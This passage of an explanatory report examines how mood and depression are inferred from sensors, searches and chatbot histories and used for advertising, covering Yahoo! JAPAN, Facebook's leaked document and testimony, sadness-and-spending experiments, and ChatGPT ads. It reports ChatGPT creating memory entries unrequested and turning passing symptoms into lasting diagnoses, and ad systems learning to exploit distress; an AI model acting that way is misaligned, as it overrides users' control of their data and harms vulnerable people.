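| Neutral | 0.41 | 0.54 | About 19% |
| Positive | 0.85 | 0.73 | About 74% |

People reported a positive mood in about 74% of windows, so a program that always predicted "positive" would have beaten the model's 66.6% accuracy. But that program would never have detected a bad mood, which the model could do to some extent. In 1,000 windows, about 77 would be negative, and the model would flag about 120 of the 1,000 as negative, 28 of them correctly. More than three-quarters of its negative flags were therefore wrong, but a flagged window was about three times as likely to be negative as one picked at random.

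The sensor model was a stepping stone. Participants answered a few times a day at most, while their phones recorded data around the clock, so the model could fill in a mood for hours when nobody had answered. The researchers used these extra labels to help train a second model, which estimated mood from web searches alone:

mood score = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each x stands for one search query and equals 1 if the person searched for it during a three-hour session, or 0 if not. Each θ is a weight that the model learns from the labeled sessions. If "can't sleep" had a weight of −0.4 and "concert tickets" a weight of +0.3, the total for a person who searched for both would be 0.1 below the starting value θ₀.

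This second model needed no app or sensors, so Yahoo! JAPAN could apply it to anyone whose searches it had stored, including those from years earlier. Its accuracy was 87% when the researchers trained it only on participants' own answers and 94% when they added the labels from the sensor model.

### How much of the 94% is real

Some of the improvement may only reflect a match between the search model's output and the sensor model's. Of the 46,318 labeled sessions behind the 94% figure, 18,916 (41%) appear to have been labeled by the sensor model, which was wrong a third of the time. Okoshi and colleagues split their data at random into training and test sets and do not report excluding the sensor model's labels from the test set. If the test set included those labels, the search model's predictions were scored as correct whenever they matched the sensor model's labels, even when those labels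 were wrong.

But the extra data probably helped a little, because agreement can't explain the whole gain. Suppose the test set had the same mix of labels and the search model matched every label that came from the sensor model. To reach 94% overall, it would still have had to predict nearly 90% of participants' own answers correctly, up from 87%.

A bigger problem is that both figures are hard to compare with guessing. The researchers balanced positive and negative sessions in the training data but not in the test data, which suggests that they left out neutral sessions. If so, always answering "positive" would have been right about 90% of the time, making 87% no better than guessing and 94% only modestly better. Precision and recall for bad moods would show whether each model does better than guessing, but the paper gives these measures only for the sensor model.

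The random split also allowed sessions from the same person into both training and test data. If someone is nearly always cheerful and looks up the same train times every morning, a model could predict their mood correctly by recognizing their habits, even if it has learned nothing about mood. A stricter test would have kept all sessions from some participants out of the training data.

The averages are better evidence that the scores reflected mood. Okoshi and colleagues scored about 11 million users a day and found that the average rose at weekends and dropped on the first working day of the week. In 2020 it fell as Covid-19 cases rose and recovered as they declined, although the researchers had finished collecting their training data in January, months before the first wave peaked in April. Random errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average of millions. But people also search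 for different things on Mondays and during a lockdown for reasons unrelated to mood. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no true measure of national mood to check the scores against.

### Do people click different ads in a bad mood?

The researchers then applied the search model to old records of 100 ads that had each run for at least 14 days. Together, the ads had about 5 billion views and 3 million clicks, or one click per 1,700 views. For each day, the researchers drew 100 million random pairs of views. When exactly one view in a pair had led to a click, they checked whether the person who clicked had the higher or lower mood score. They called an ad's day "positive" if the clickers usually had the higher score. Drawing so many pairs made the results stable but couldn't add information beyond the 2,100 or so clicks that an average ad received daily.

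If mood made no difference, each day would be like a coin toss. The chance of getting the same side at least 13 times in 14 tosses is:

2 × (14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 30 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.18%

Among 100 ads, chance would therefore produce about 0.2 such results, but Okoshi and colleagues found six. Ads that did better with people in a good mood contained words such as "free" and "deals", while those that did better with people in a bad one promised relief from complaints. The company kept the ads confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the complaints were back pain, debt or something else.

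Six is far too many to attribute to coin-toss luck, but this doesn't show that mood affected the clicks, because the pairs mostly compared different people. For example, people in debt search for loans and late-payment rules, which could lower their mood scores, and they are more likely to click on an ad for debt advice whether they feel good or bad that day. The ad would then have a "negative" day 14 times out of 14. The coin-toss calculation treats each day as a new trial, but a lasting difference between the people who click and those who don't would show up again every day.

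The effect of mood is also hard to separate from the effect of the searches used to calculate the score. Somebody who searches for a back-pain remedy may get a low mood score and then click on an ad for back-pain relief. In that case the score adds little to the query, and choosing the ad by the query alone would have worked as well. To isolate mood, the researchers would have had to compare the same person on good and bad days, or show ads at random and see whether the response changed with mood.

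The result also doesn't show how large the effect was. An ad whose clickers had the lower score in 51% of pairs would count the same each day as one whose clickers had it in 80%. Okoshi and colleagues planned a service that would vary ads by mood, but wrote that they first needed a way to predict which ads suited which mood. Their study is good evidence that a large search company could produce mood scores and connect them to ad records, but weaker evidence that doing so would have been profitable.

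### Why a score that is usually wrong can still pay

Chat histories allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare them with a standard questionnaire. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. Of the participants, 195 scored 10 or more, the threshold for at least moderate symptoms, though this isn't a diagnosis.

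On average, 5.7% of this group's ChatGPT conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. They also had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7%, and used words such as "I" and "my" more often. But many people without symptoms also chat at night and write about themselves, so the groups overlap heavily.

Sehgal and colleagues' best classifier, which used only the kinds of words people typed, was weak, with an AUROC of 0.591. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one with milder or no symptoms, it would score the first person higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its standard setting, it identified 48.7% of the people with at least moderate symptoms, and 34.1% of the people it flagged had symptoms that severe. The researchers concluded that it was not good enough for screening.

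It would be wrong even more often in a population with less depression. A quarter of the participants were above the threshold, and the published figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 32% of the people below it. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 10% are above the threshold, and the classifier performs as it did in the study:

| | At least moderate symptoms | Fewer symptoms | Total |
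|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 289 | 338 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 611 | 662 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 338 flags, 49 (about 14%) are correct. A doctor who contacted every flagged user would alarm 289 people unnecessarily and still miss 51 who might need help. But a flagged user is 1.4 times as likely to have symptoms as a user picked at random, which can be enough to be useful to an advertiser.

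Imagine a company that earns $40 from each new customer for its therapy app and pays $32 per 1,000 ad views. Suppose that people above the threshold sign up after 3 in every 1,000 views and other people after 1 in every 2,000. These prices and rates are invented, but they show how the calculation works for a million views:

| Who sees the ad | Views by people with symptoms | New customers | Revenue | Cost | Profit or loss |
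|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 750 | $30,000 | $32,000 | −$2,000 |
| Flagged users | 144,000 | 860 | $34,400 | $32,000 | +$2,400 |

The classifier turns a loss into a profit, even though 856,000 of the million views still go to people below the threshold. The advertiser can tolerate these errors because each wasted view costs it about three cents, whereas a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm. Better targeting would raise the profit further.

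The profit depends on people with symptoms buying more. This is plausible for a therapy app, because they have more use for one, but distress may not make people buy more in general. The platform might also charge more for the flagged audience. At $35 per 1,000 views, the advertiser in this example would lose money again.

People therefore can't rely on a system's inaccuracy to protect them. Most of the people it labels as depressed may not be, but they would still see the ads. If the platform kept the label or passed it on, they could also end up with a false health record they can't correct.

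### What a chatbot conversation adds

Sehgal and colleagues' classifier probably understates what a company could learn from chats. It used only language and left out the time of day. It was also a simple statistical model, while today's language models can interpret the meaning of a message. For example, they can recognize grief without counting pronouns when somebody writes that they haven't been to work since their brother died.

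Sehgal and colleagues found some association with depressive symptoms even in ChatGPT's replies alone, which contained more validating language for people with higher symptom scores. An ad system that matched ads only to the replies could therefore still pick up some signs of these symptoms.

A conversation can also reveal much about the rest of a person's life. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examined how many of 21 personal attributes could be correctly inferred from what a user disclosed. On the more conservative measure, the average was about 6.9 per conversation. Companies that sell companionship would be interested in one of these attributes, how often the person gets social or emotional support.

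People in greater distress did not expose more information per conversation in that study, and the paper describes the risk as similar for everyone. But Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms have more of these conversations, so they probably expose more over time.

How long the information lasts depends partly on the chatbot's memory, a feature that stores notes about a user for later conversations. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found personal health data in 21.3% of the conversations. They also found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request from the user.

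Some of those entries recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses. If Maya mentioned sleeping badly all week, for example, an entry might describe her as having insomnia. Yahoo! JAPAN's researchers tried to estimate a mood that might pass within hours, using a new score for every three-hour session. A stored trait, by contrast, remains after the person feels better, and an ad system with access to it could use it months later.

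These findings concern what chats contain and what a program can extract from them, but they do not show that an operator has used an inferred mood to sell ads. The best-known allegations of that kind are about Facebook and predate its AI chatbots.

### The leaked Facebook document

On May 1, 2017, The Australian reported on a confidential Facebook document about young people's emotions. Facebook had shared its research with an advertiser, according to RNZ (2017), New Zealand's public broadcaster. The Conversation reported that the analysis covered 6.4 million young people in school, university or work. According to the document, Facebook could tell when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or like "a failure".

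Facebook called the article misleading. Its *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) states that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". According to the statement, an Australian researcher did the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Facebook said the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It conceded that the research had not gone through its normal review.

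Some of the published extracts fit this account. The marketing publication WARC quoted a passage that associates Monday to Thursday with "building confidence" and the weekend with "broadcasting achievements". These findings describe millions of people at once and don't require scoring any individual. They resemble Yahoo! JAPAN's weekly mood rhythm more than its ad test.

A cosmetics company that learns when teenagers tend to feel unsure of themselves can still run its ads on those days without knowing how any particular teenager feels. Other extracts from the document are harder to reconcile with Facebook's denial. Strümke and colleagues, drawing on a press report, write that the document outlined how Facebook could target "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and indicated that Facebook was interested in helping advertisers reach those who wanted to lose weight. If so, Facebook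 was at least presenting the ability to time ads to people's emotions as a selling point.

The document is therefore good evidence that Facebook studied young people's emotions and told an advertiser about them, because the company admitted doing so. It doesn't show that any ad reached a teenager because of a detected mood. Showing that would require records of an actual campaign, such as the audience an advertiser selected or the data the delivery system used.

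### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and was a director of global public policy there, told a Senate subcommittee on April 9, 2025, that the company could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless, helpless or like a failure. She said it shared this with advertisers as a good moment to sell the teenagers something. She gave the example of a 13-year-old girl who deletes a selfie and then sees an ad for a beauty product, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

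Meta rejected her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", as Gülen (2025), in *Whistleblower*, reported.

Senator Cory Booker later asked Sarah Wynn-Williams in writing how the targeting worked and how common it was. In her reply, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she described a system that combined posts, photos, private conversations and data from brokers to work out a person's emotional state. She called the practice "widespread throughout my years at Meta".

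The two documents she cited support less than that. One was 2016 marketing research that advised brands in Australia and New Zealand on how to "tap into emotions", which advertisers have long tried to do. The other was a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from what people write on a social network. Companies patent many things they never build. Emotional stability is also a lasting trait, so a system that measured it wouldn't necessarily detect that a girl felt bad on a particular afternoon.

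The passage from her book that Booker quoted describes the document leaked in 2017 and gives the same list of feelings, so she isn't a wholly separate source for what that document contained. But she worked on the policy team while Facebook was deciding how to respond to the leak, and Gülen reports that she recalled telling an executive that the company didn't need to make money this way. Her example of the deleted selfie is specific enough to check against Meta's records.

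Internal messages give her account some support. Grassley (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in an April letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In an exchange about how to answer The Australian, Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feeling. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

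This exchange weakens Facebook's 2017 denial because it suggests that senior staff doubted a claim close to the public one, but it is not an admission. Sherman may have known that such targeting took place, or he may have meant that Facebook's tools were so flexible that nobody could rule it out. For example, an advertiser could have chosen people interested in dieting even if Facebook offered no category called "insecure". The public statement left this possibility open, because it denied only that the company offered tools for targeting emotional states.

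Senators later obtained a draft presentation on a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. The study examined which emotions led them to share material from brands, and was intended for an audience including brands and advertising agencies, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025). The senators argued that the study appeared to contradict Facebook's denial. That argument seems too strong, since advertisers can use a study of 1,000 respondents to decide what kind of ad to make without learning which teenagers are sad. The study does show that Facebook's interest in using young people's emotions to sell went beyond one researcher in Australia.

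Meta has also argued that it has little financial reason to single out teenagers. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in a 2026 trial that the app makes "less money from teens than from any other demographic", as Huamani and Ortutay reported for the Associated Press. He said that teenagers tend not to click on ads and that many have little money to spend. His point about current revenue is fair, but it is weak evidence of whether Facebook offered advertisers emotional targeting a decade ago. If teenagers rarely click on ads, a company may even have more reason to look for the moments when they do.

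Meta has not released the records that would settle the matter. It gave Grassley's staff research presentations that were already public and pointed them to a policy on new targeting categories, which it had updated after the 2017 article. It did not dispute that the messages were genuine. In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote that Meta had still not fully answered, and they attached a list of internal documents that whistleblowers had identified. Wynn-Williams sued Meta that June. In July, Grassley was still asking for a full response, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

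| | Yahoo! JAPAN | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Could it infer emotions? | Yes, with many errors about individuals | It described itself as able to; its accuracy is unknown |
| Did it offer this to advertisers? | It planned a service | It shared research with an advertiser; it denies offering a targeting tool |
| Did an inferred mood decide who saw an ad? | No, the test used past ads | Wynn-Williams says yes, Meta says no, and no campaign records are public |

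Even complete answers about Facebook's tools might miss some targeting based on emotional states. Strümke and colleagues point out that a system built only to maximize clicks or viewing time can learn on its own to exploit a vulnerability. If people who feel hopeless linger on gloomy posts, the system will show them more of those posts, even if no employee ever created a label for hopelessness. An ad system could similarly learn that certain late-night behavior predicts clicks on a certain product. The company could then truthfully deny having a mood category even though the ads people saw depended on their moods.

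Strümke and colleagues propose testing whether a system treats vulnerable people differently and whether it has formed an internal representation of their condition. Outsiders can't easily run either test, because they would need the platform's models and delivery records as well as reliable information about users' mental health. Such tests are more important now that Meta uses conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads, because users can state feelings in those conversations that its systems once had to infer from signals such as a deleted photo.

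## Whether distress makes people easier to sell to

A mood score is worth paying for only if mood affects what people buy. Yahoo! JAPAN's old ad records couldn't show whether it does, but experiments can test this directly by making randomly chosen people sad and comparing their choices with other people's. These experiments suggest that sadness can make people willing to pay more, though the effect looks modest and most of the studies are small.

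### What sad people pay for a water bottle

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) reported an experiment in which students watched a sad, disgusting or neutral film clip. Some of them then chose between a set of highlighters and various sums of cash. The sad students gave up about 30% more cash for the highlighters than the neutral group did. Disgusted students gave up less, so feeling bad alone didn't explain the effect.

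In *Misery is not Miserly*, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008) paid 33 young adults $10 each, then showed them either a scene in which a boy's mentor dies or a clip about the Great Barrier Reef. The sad group wrote about how such a situation would affect them, and the other group wrote about their daily activities. Everyone could then spend their earnings on an insulated water bottle. They said whether they would buy it at each price from $0 to $10, knowing that one price, drawn at random, would count. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because by understating what they would pay, they could only lose a bottle they wanted.

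The sad participants were willing to pay $2.11 on average, compared with $0.56 for the others. This nearly fourfold difference is probably too large to be typical. Only 31 people remained in the analysis, and studies that small can detect an effect only when they happen to measure a big one. Here, a difference half as large would not have been statistically significant.

Cryder and colleagues also counted how often each person wrote "I", "me", "my" or "myself". Sadness was linked to higher prices only among people who used these words a lot. The researchers suggest that a sad person who is thinking about themselves feels diminished and wants something new to make up for it. This is relevant to chatbots because people who confide in one often write about how a loss affects them, and ChatGPT users with more depressive symptoms use first-person words more often. But the researchers didn't randomly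 assign anyone to write more about themselves, so something that accompanies self-focus, rather than self-focus itself, may make people pay more.

Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the 2004 experiment with 111 students, new film clips and a water bottle instead of highlighters. The sad students valued the bottle at $6.42, compared with $5.35 for the others, a difference of 20%. Half the students in each group could eat popcorn during the film, which the researchers expected to weaken the effect by offering another comfort. If anything, the gap was wider with popcorn ($1.56) than without it ($0.61), although the groups were too small to show whether the two gaps really differed. The students without popcorn more closely matched the original experiment, so the replication is less solid than its overall result suggests. It also shares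 an author with both earlier studies, and Garg and colleagues call for larger replications involving several laboratories.

A larger experiment by a different team found that mood had no significant effect on how far people would travel for a better beach. In *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change*, Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) showed happy, sad or neutral clips to 298 participants in New Zealand, who then chose between beaches that differed in water quality, fish populations and distance from home. An earlier study with the same design had the same result.

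This null result doesn't directly contradict the others. The choices were hypothetical, and participants were asked to accept a longer drive rather than spend money, which a sad person might find especially unappealing. The sadness may also have been too weak. Participants reported feeling less happy after the sad clips, but software that reads facial expressions detected no such change.

The last column of the table shows the approximate chance that a randomly chosen sad participant valued the item more than a randomly chosen neutral participant did, calculated from each published effect size. A value of 50% would mean no effect.

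| Study | Participants | What they chose | Effect of sadness | Chance that the sad person valued it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | 199, about 33 per group | Highlighters or cash | About 30% more | 64% |
| Cryder and colleagues | 33 | A water bottle, with their own earnings | $2.11 instead of $0.56 | 84% |
| Garg and colleagues | 111 | A water bottle or cash | $6.42 instead of $5.35 | 61% |
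| Xu and colleagues | 298 | Hypothetical trips to beaches | Not significant | – |

Garg and colleagues combined their result with the 2004 one. Their estimate works out to 62%, with a plausible range from 53% (barely an effect) to 71%.

Even a modest effect could interest an advertiser. Suppose a sleep app costs $40 and Maya would normally pay at most $35. If sadness raised her limit by 20%, to $42, she would buy it. Somebody who would normally pay at most $20 still wouldn't buy it, so the extra sales would come from people who were already close to buying. But nobody in these experiments bought a subscription, and an effect on the price people will pay for a cheap bottle may not carry over to subscriptions.

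The study's timing does apply to ads shown during a chat. Participants made their choices minutes after the film, and an ad beneath a chatbot's answer can appear seconds after someone describes a loss. An ad retargeted the next day might arrive after the mood has passed.

### Taking less money to get it now

Sadness may also make people less willing to wait for money. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) asked people to choose between money immediately and a payment three months later. The typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the typical neutral participant to avoid the wait.

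If a person in a neutral mood would take $60 today instead of $100 in three months, a sad person would settle for between $40 and $52. Taking $40 now instead of $100 in three months is like borrowing $40 at 150% interest for the quarter. Sad participants wanted something immediately but weren't more impatient in general, a pattern economists call present bias. This would help a lender offering cash within the hour.

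In *I Feel Therefore I Decide*, Calluso, Devetag and Donato (2021) tested the idea independently. They recruited 321 people online, had them read a short text designed to produce one emotion, and offered each person 168 choices between £10 now and a larger sum one week to six months later. Sad participants were again more impatient than neutral ones, and angry, frightened and disgusted participants were too. Disgust had made no difference in the 2013 study. All these emotions also made people more willing to choose a risky reward over a certain one.

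So the two teams agree about sadness but not about whether its effect is unique. Research on negative emotions in general has also produced inconsistent results, as *The influence of anger on delay discounting* notes. Calluso and colleagues' study has two further weaknesses. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers excluded 62 people who had given the same answer every time. Anyone who always took the £10 was among the most impatient people in the study, so removing them could have distorted the comparison.

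The results make it plausible that a sad person would be more open to an expensive loan or a bet. But neither experiment offered participants a loan or a bet, and turning down a future payment is a different decision from taking on debt. A chatbot's recommendation of a predatory loan also doesn't become more persuasive simply because the user is sad.

### Shopping to feel better

Selling to sad people would be easier to defend if buying things relieved their sadness. In *The benefits of retail therapy*, Rick, Pereira and Burson (2014) tested this by showing 100 adults a sad film scene and then 12 products, such as slippers and headphones. Half chose four products for an imaginary shopping cart, and the rest chose the four most useful for travel. Afterward, those who had filled a cart were 2.9 points sadder than before the film on a 100-point scale, and the others were 8.1 points sadder.

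The researchers think the shoppers felt better because choosing freely restored a sense of control, which sadness takes away. In a second experiment, students could spend a $5 budget on office supplies or trade it for $1 in cash. All of them got what they chose, but some believed a computer had picked it at random. Sad students felt better when they thought the choice had been their own. Angry students didn't, perhaps because anger is usually about what other people have done.

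These findings support browsing more than they support advertising. The shoppers in the first experiment felt better without buying or owning anything, so filling a cart and closing the page might have worked just as well. Rick and colleagues also measured mood only shortly after the choice, and a purchase that feels good at first can feel worse when the credit-card bill arrives.

People who shop to cheer themselves up often report that it works. The British Psychological Society summarized a study in which researchers questioned nearly 200 shoppers on their way into and out of a US mall. Those who arrived in a bad mood were more likely to report buying an unplanned treat. From this and two further studies, the researchers concluded that retail therapy generally works and has few emotional side effects. However, most participants were students, and they rated their own moods.

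Whether a purchase helps may depend on the type of product. *When 'retail therapy' makes you feel worse* (ASU News, 2016) describes studies of several hundred students by Monika Lisjak of Arizona State University. She found that people can feel worse after buying something that recalls a recent setback, such as a book on how to do the kind of project they have just failed at. This is a problem for contextual advertising. If Maya tells a chatbot that she did badly in a presentation, a public speaking course may be the best match, but it may also be the purchase most likely to make her feel worse. New shoes would be a poorer match but might cheer her up more.

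### Spending outside the laboratory

Some field evidence instead links happiness to higher spending. Evan Polman, a marketing professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked over 300 students how happy they were and gave each of them $10 to spend or save over a week. Happier students spent more, according to Swift's *Shopping study challenges retail therapy theory*. FORRT's *Good and bad shopping vibes*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists this as a successful replication of a 1996 study in which researchers questioned people leaving a shop and found that spending rose by 12% for each extra point of happiness on a six-point scale.

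The 1996 shoppers may have been happy because of what they had just bought. Polman avoided this problem by asking about happiness first, but his result is still a correlation. Happier students may have had more money of their own or gone out more.

Polman's team also rated how practical or indulgent each purchase was. Students tended to spend more on luxuries when happy and on necessities when sad. This could explain why sad people paid more for a water bottle in the laboratory, although it fits poorly with the mall shoppers who bought themselves treats. If Polman's pattern holds, sadness would help sell products that seem necessary but have little effect on sales of other products. Sellers can easily present a mental-health app or a sleep aid as a necessity.

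None of these studies concerned people who were seriously unwell. For evidence on this group, campaigners often cite surveys by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity. In 2016 it surveyed nearly 5,500 people who had experienced mental-health problems, and more than nine in ten said they spent more than usual when unwell.

Such a survey is good evidence that many people recognize the pattern in their own lives, and respondents may know things that bank records don't show, such as why they bought something. It can't establish how common the pattern is among everyone with a mental illness, because people with money troubles have more reason to answer a survey about money. Respondents may also remember bad weeks better than ordinary ones. Their answers can't be used to separate the effect of illness from the effects of things that often come with it, such as losing a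 job or spending whole days at home with a phone.

Clinical research is more specific about who is at risk. Strümke and colleagues cite studies in which compulsive buying was frequent among people with bipolar disorder during manic phases, and in which 29% of depressed patients also had an impulse-control disorder. That category covers more than shopping, so the figure isn't the share of depressed people who overspend. A person in a manic phase may feel wonderful, so an ad system that looked only for low moods would miss them.

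Gambling problems and depression often occur together, but it is hard to tell which causes the other, since depression can lead someone to gamble and losses can make a gambler depressed. A betting company gains from reaching such a person in either case. High-cost credit raises similar doubts, because debt can be a cause of distress as well as a result of it. Diet products raise a different concern, because someone with an eating disorder may be eager to buy one and would be harmed by using it, even at a fair price.

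### Ads matched to personality

Research on personality comes closer to testing real ads. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues ran Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. They targeted people whose page likes suggested they were extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and wrote different ads for each group. Ads that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't.

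Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's delivery system selects who within it sees each ad, based on who is likely to respond. If two ads both target extraverts but Facebook shows the first mainly to keen online shoppers, the first will sell more even if its wording makes no difference.

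Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their argument is reasonable, because the system would have had to find better customers for the matching ad in each audience, which is less likely than favoring one ad throughout. But this could still happen, because the system learns separately who responds to each ad. The campaigns show that matched ads performed better on Facebook as it actually works. It is less clear how much of the gain came from persuasion, and the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

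The experiments targeted personality rather than distress. They make it more plausible that an ad written for someone's state of mind would sell better, but they didn't test such an ad. Strümke and colleagues consider it unclear how well this kind of fine-grained targeting persuades individuals.

Buyers can also benefit when a product matches their personality. *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality* analyzed more than 76,000 bank transactions and found that people whose purchases suited their personality reported being more satisfied with their lives. Satisfied people may be better at choosing, but the finding is a reason not to treat every psychologically matched ad as harmful.

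### When targeting becomes exploitation

Strümke and colleagues define people as vulnerable when their psychological characteristics make it "particularly difficult for them to make autonomous choices" with a full view of the consequences. The characteristic can be a temporary state, such as an evening of anxiety, or a lasting trait, such as an anxiety disorder. Someone who feels hopeless at four in the morning but would decide differently after breakfast is in a vulnerable state. Waiting a few hours may not help someone who has had severe depression for years.

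The definition concerns a person's ability to choose, so being sad doesn't automatically make someone vulnerable. Vulnerability also depends on what is for sale, and a person who is vulnerable to one product might still be capable of choosing another, such as a mattress. Strümke and colleagues, for example, pair increased risk-taking in bipolar disorder with online gambling, and poor impulse control with in-game purchases.

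One argument about exploitation starts from the fact that a system can learn to use a vulnerability without anybody intending it. Showing more taco recipes to someone who lingers on them is harmless, but responding the same way to behavior that is part of an illness may make the illness worse while the company's figures improve. On this account, the targeting is exploitative because the company profits from a weakness in a way that may harm the person.

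Strümke and colleagues suggest testing whether an ad system exploits vulnerability by giving it data on people with poor impulse control and on a comparison group. If it marks significantly more of the first group as likely buyers, it is probably using their vulnerability. The test is sensible but can't identify exploitation by itself. An ad system for a depression treatment should also mark more depressed people as likely buyers, because they are the ones who need it. Someone still has to judge whether the product helps the people targeted and whether the ad leaves them able to refuse.

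Zard goes further and argues that manipulation is a more serious concern about behavioral advertising than privacy or discrimination. The paper analyzes what manipulation means and how online advertising works, but it doesn't measure how ads affect people. It leaves the question of how wrong such manipulation is for separate work.

In the experiments, sad participants paid more for ordinary goods or gave up money to get paid sooner, so sadness may leave buyers worse off. The amounts were small, and no study followed participants long enough to see whether they regretted it. The claim that ads timed to distress push people into debt or make them more ill is an inference from these results, people's own accounts and clinical research. Testing it would mean tracking the spending and symptoms of similar people in distress who did and did not receive such ads. Deliberately exposing unwell people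 to gambling ads would be unethical, but researchers could withhold ads from a random group and see whether its members do better.

### When an ad might help

Depression can also make people harder for most advertisers to sell to, because it often takes away energy and interest in things they used to enjoy. A film clip that makes a healthy student sad for a few minutes is therefore a poor substitute for depression. Older theories of mood predict that sad people are also harder to sell to, because people who feel low tend to value everything less. Cryder and colleagues note that depressed people, like sad ones, tend to focus on themselves and have low self-worth, so their theory could also predict that depressed people spend more. They left that question to future studies.

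If depression does reduce buying, it may also stop people from looking for treatment. Someone who has slept badly for months may not know that effective treatments for insomnia exist, or may lack the energy to search for one. An ad that appears when they mention the problem could start them on something that works, and a rule against all such ads would remove that chance. Detecting distress also has helpful uses. Strümke and colleagues point out that Facebook has offered suicide-prevention tools for over a decade.

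The argument is strongest when the product works and the person can afford it, but an auction that ranks ads by bid and fit doesn't select for either. The seller of a worthless supplement with a bigger profit margin could outbid the seller of an effective program and win the ad slot. A chatbot could also tell Maya about insomnia treatments, including free ones, in its ordinary answer, without anyone paying for the mention.

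## Ads in general-purpose assistants and the filters for mental-health topics

OpenAI and Meta both earn advertising money from conversations with their assistants. OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers, while Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI promises to keep ads away from conversations on sensitive topics such as mental health, and Meta promises not to use such conversations for ad targeting. These sensitive-topic exclusions depend on software correctly identifying which conversations they cover.

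### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the free and Go tiers. Its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), gave the example of a user researching recipes who sees an ad for meal kits. OpenAI has since announced pilots in eight more countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan. By August 31, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of how such platforms set prices.

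Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model processes several turns of the conversation to infer what the user wants, and the system then holds an auction. Qiu and Mei (2026) describe it in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. OpenAI hasn't published a formula, but the textbook version of such an auction works much like the sleep-app auction described earlier, in which a well-matched ad can beat a higher bid.

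A filter for mental-health topics has to work outside the calculation that combines an ad's bid with its relevance. If a user's distress only lowered the relevance score, a high enough bid could still get the ad shown. OpenAI describes its placement check as a separate, final step.

If a user has ad personalization turned on, the system can use past chats, stored memories and earlier reactions to ads as well as the current conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that past chats and memories play no part, which matches what OpenAI describes for people who have turned personalization off.

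### What advertisers learn about users

OpenAI tells users that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. It promises never to give them chats, memories, names, email addresses, IP addresses or sensitive information such as health data. If OpenAI keeps that promise, an advertiser learns much less from ChatGPT than Facebook learned from BetterHelp, because OpenAI matches ads to users itself.

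Advertisers can learn more about people who respond to their ads. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers see the messages people send them through an ad. If Maya clicked an ad for a sleep app and told its agent why she wakes at four, she would be telling the company directly, which a filter that decides where ads appear can't prevent.

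Advertisers can also upload lists of customers or prospects to OpenAI to build what it calls custom audiences, according to the marketing agency TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*. BetterHelp used the same kind of audience matching on Facebook. OpenAI could learn from an uploaded list that people have insomnia, even if they never mentioned it to ChatGPT. The resulting ad could appear beside a conversation about recipes without breaking any rule about sensitive conversations.

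### How Meta uses conversations with its AI

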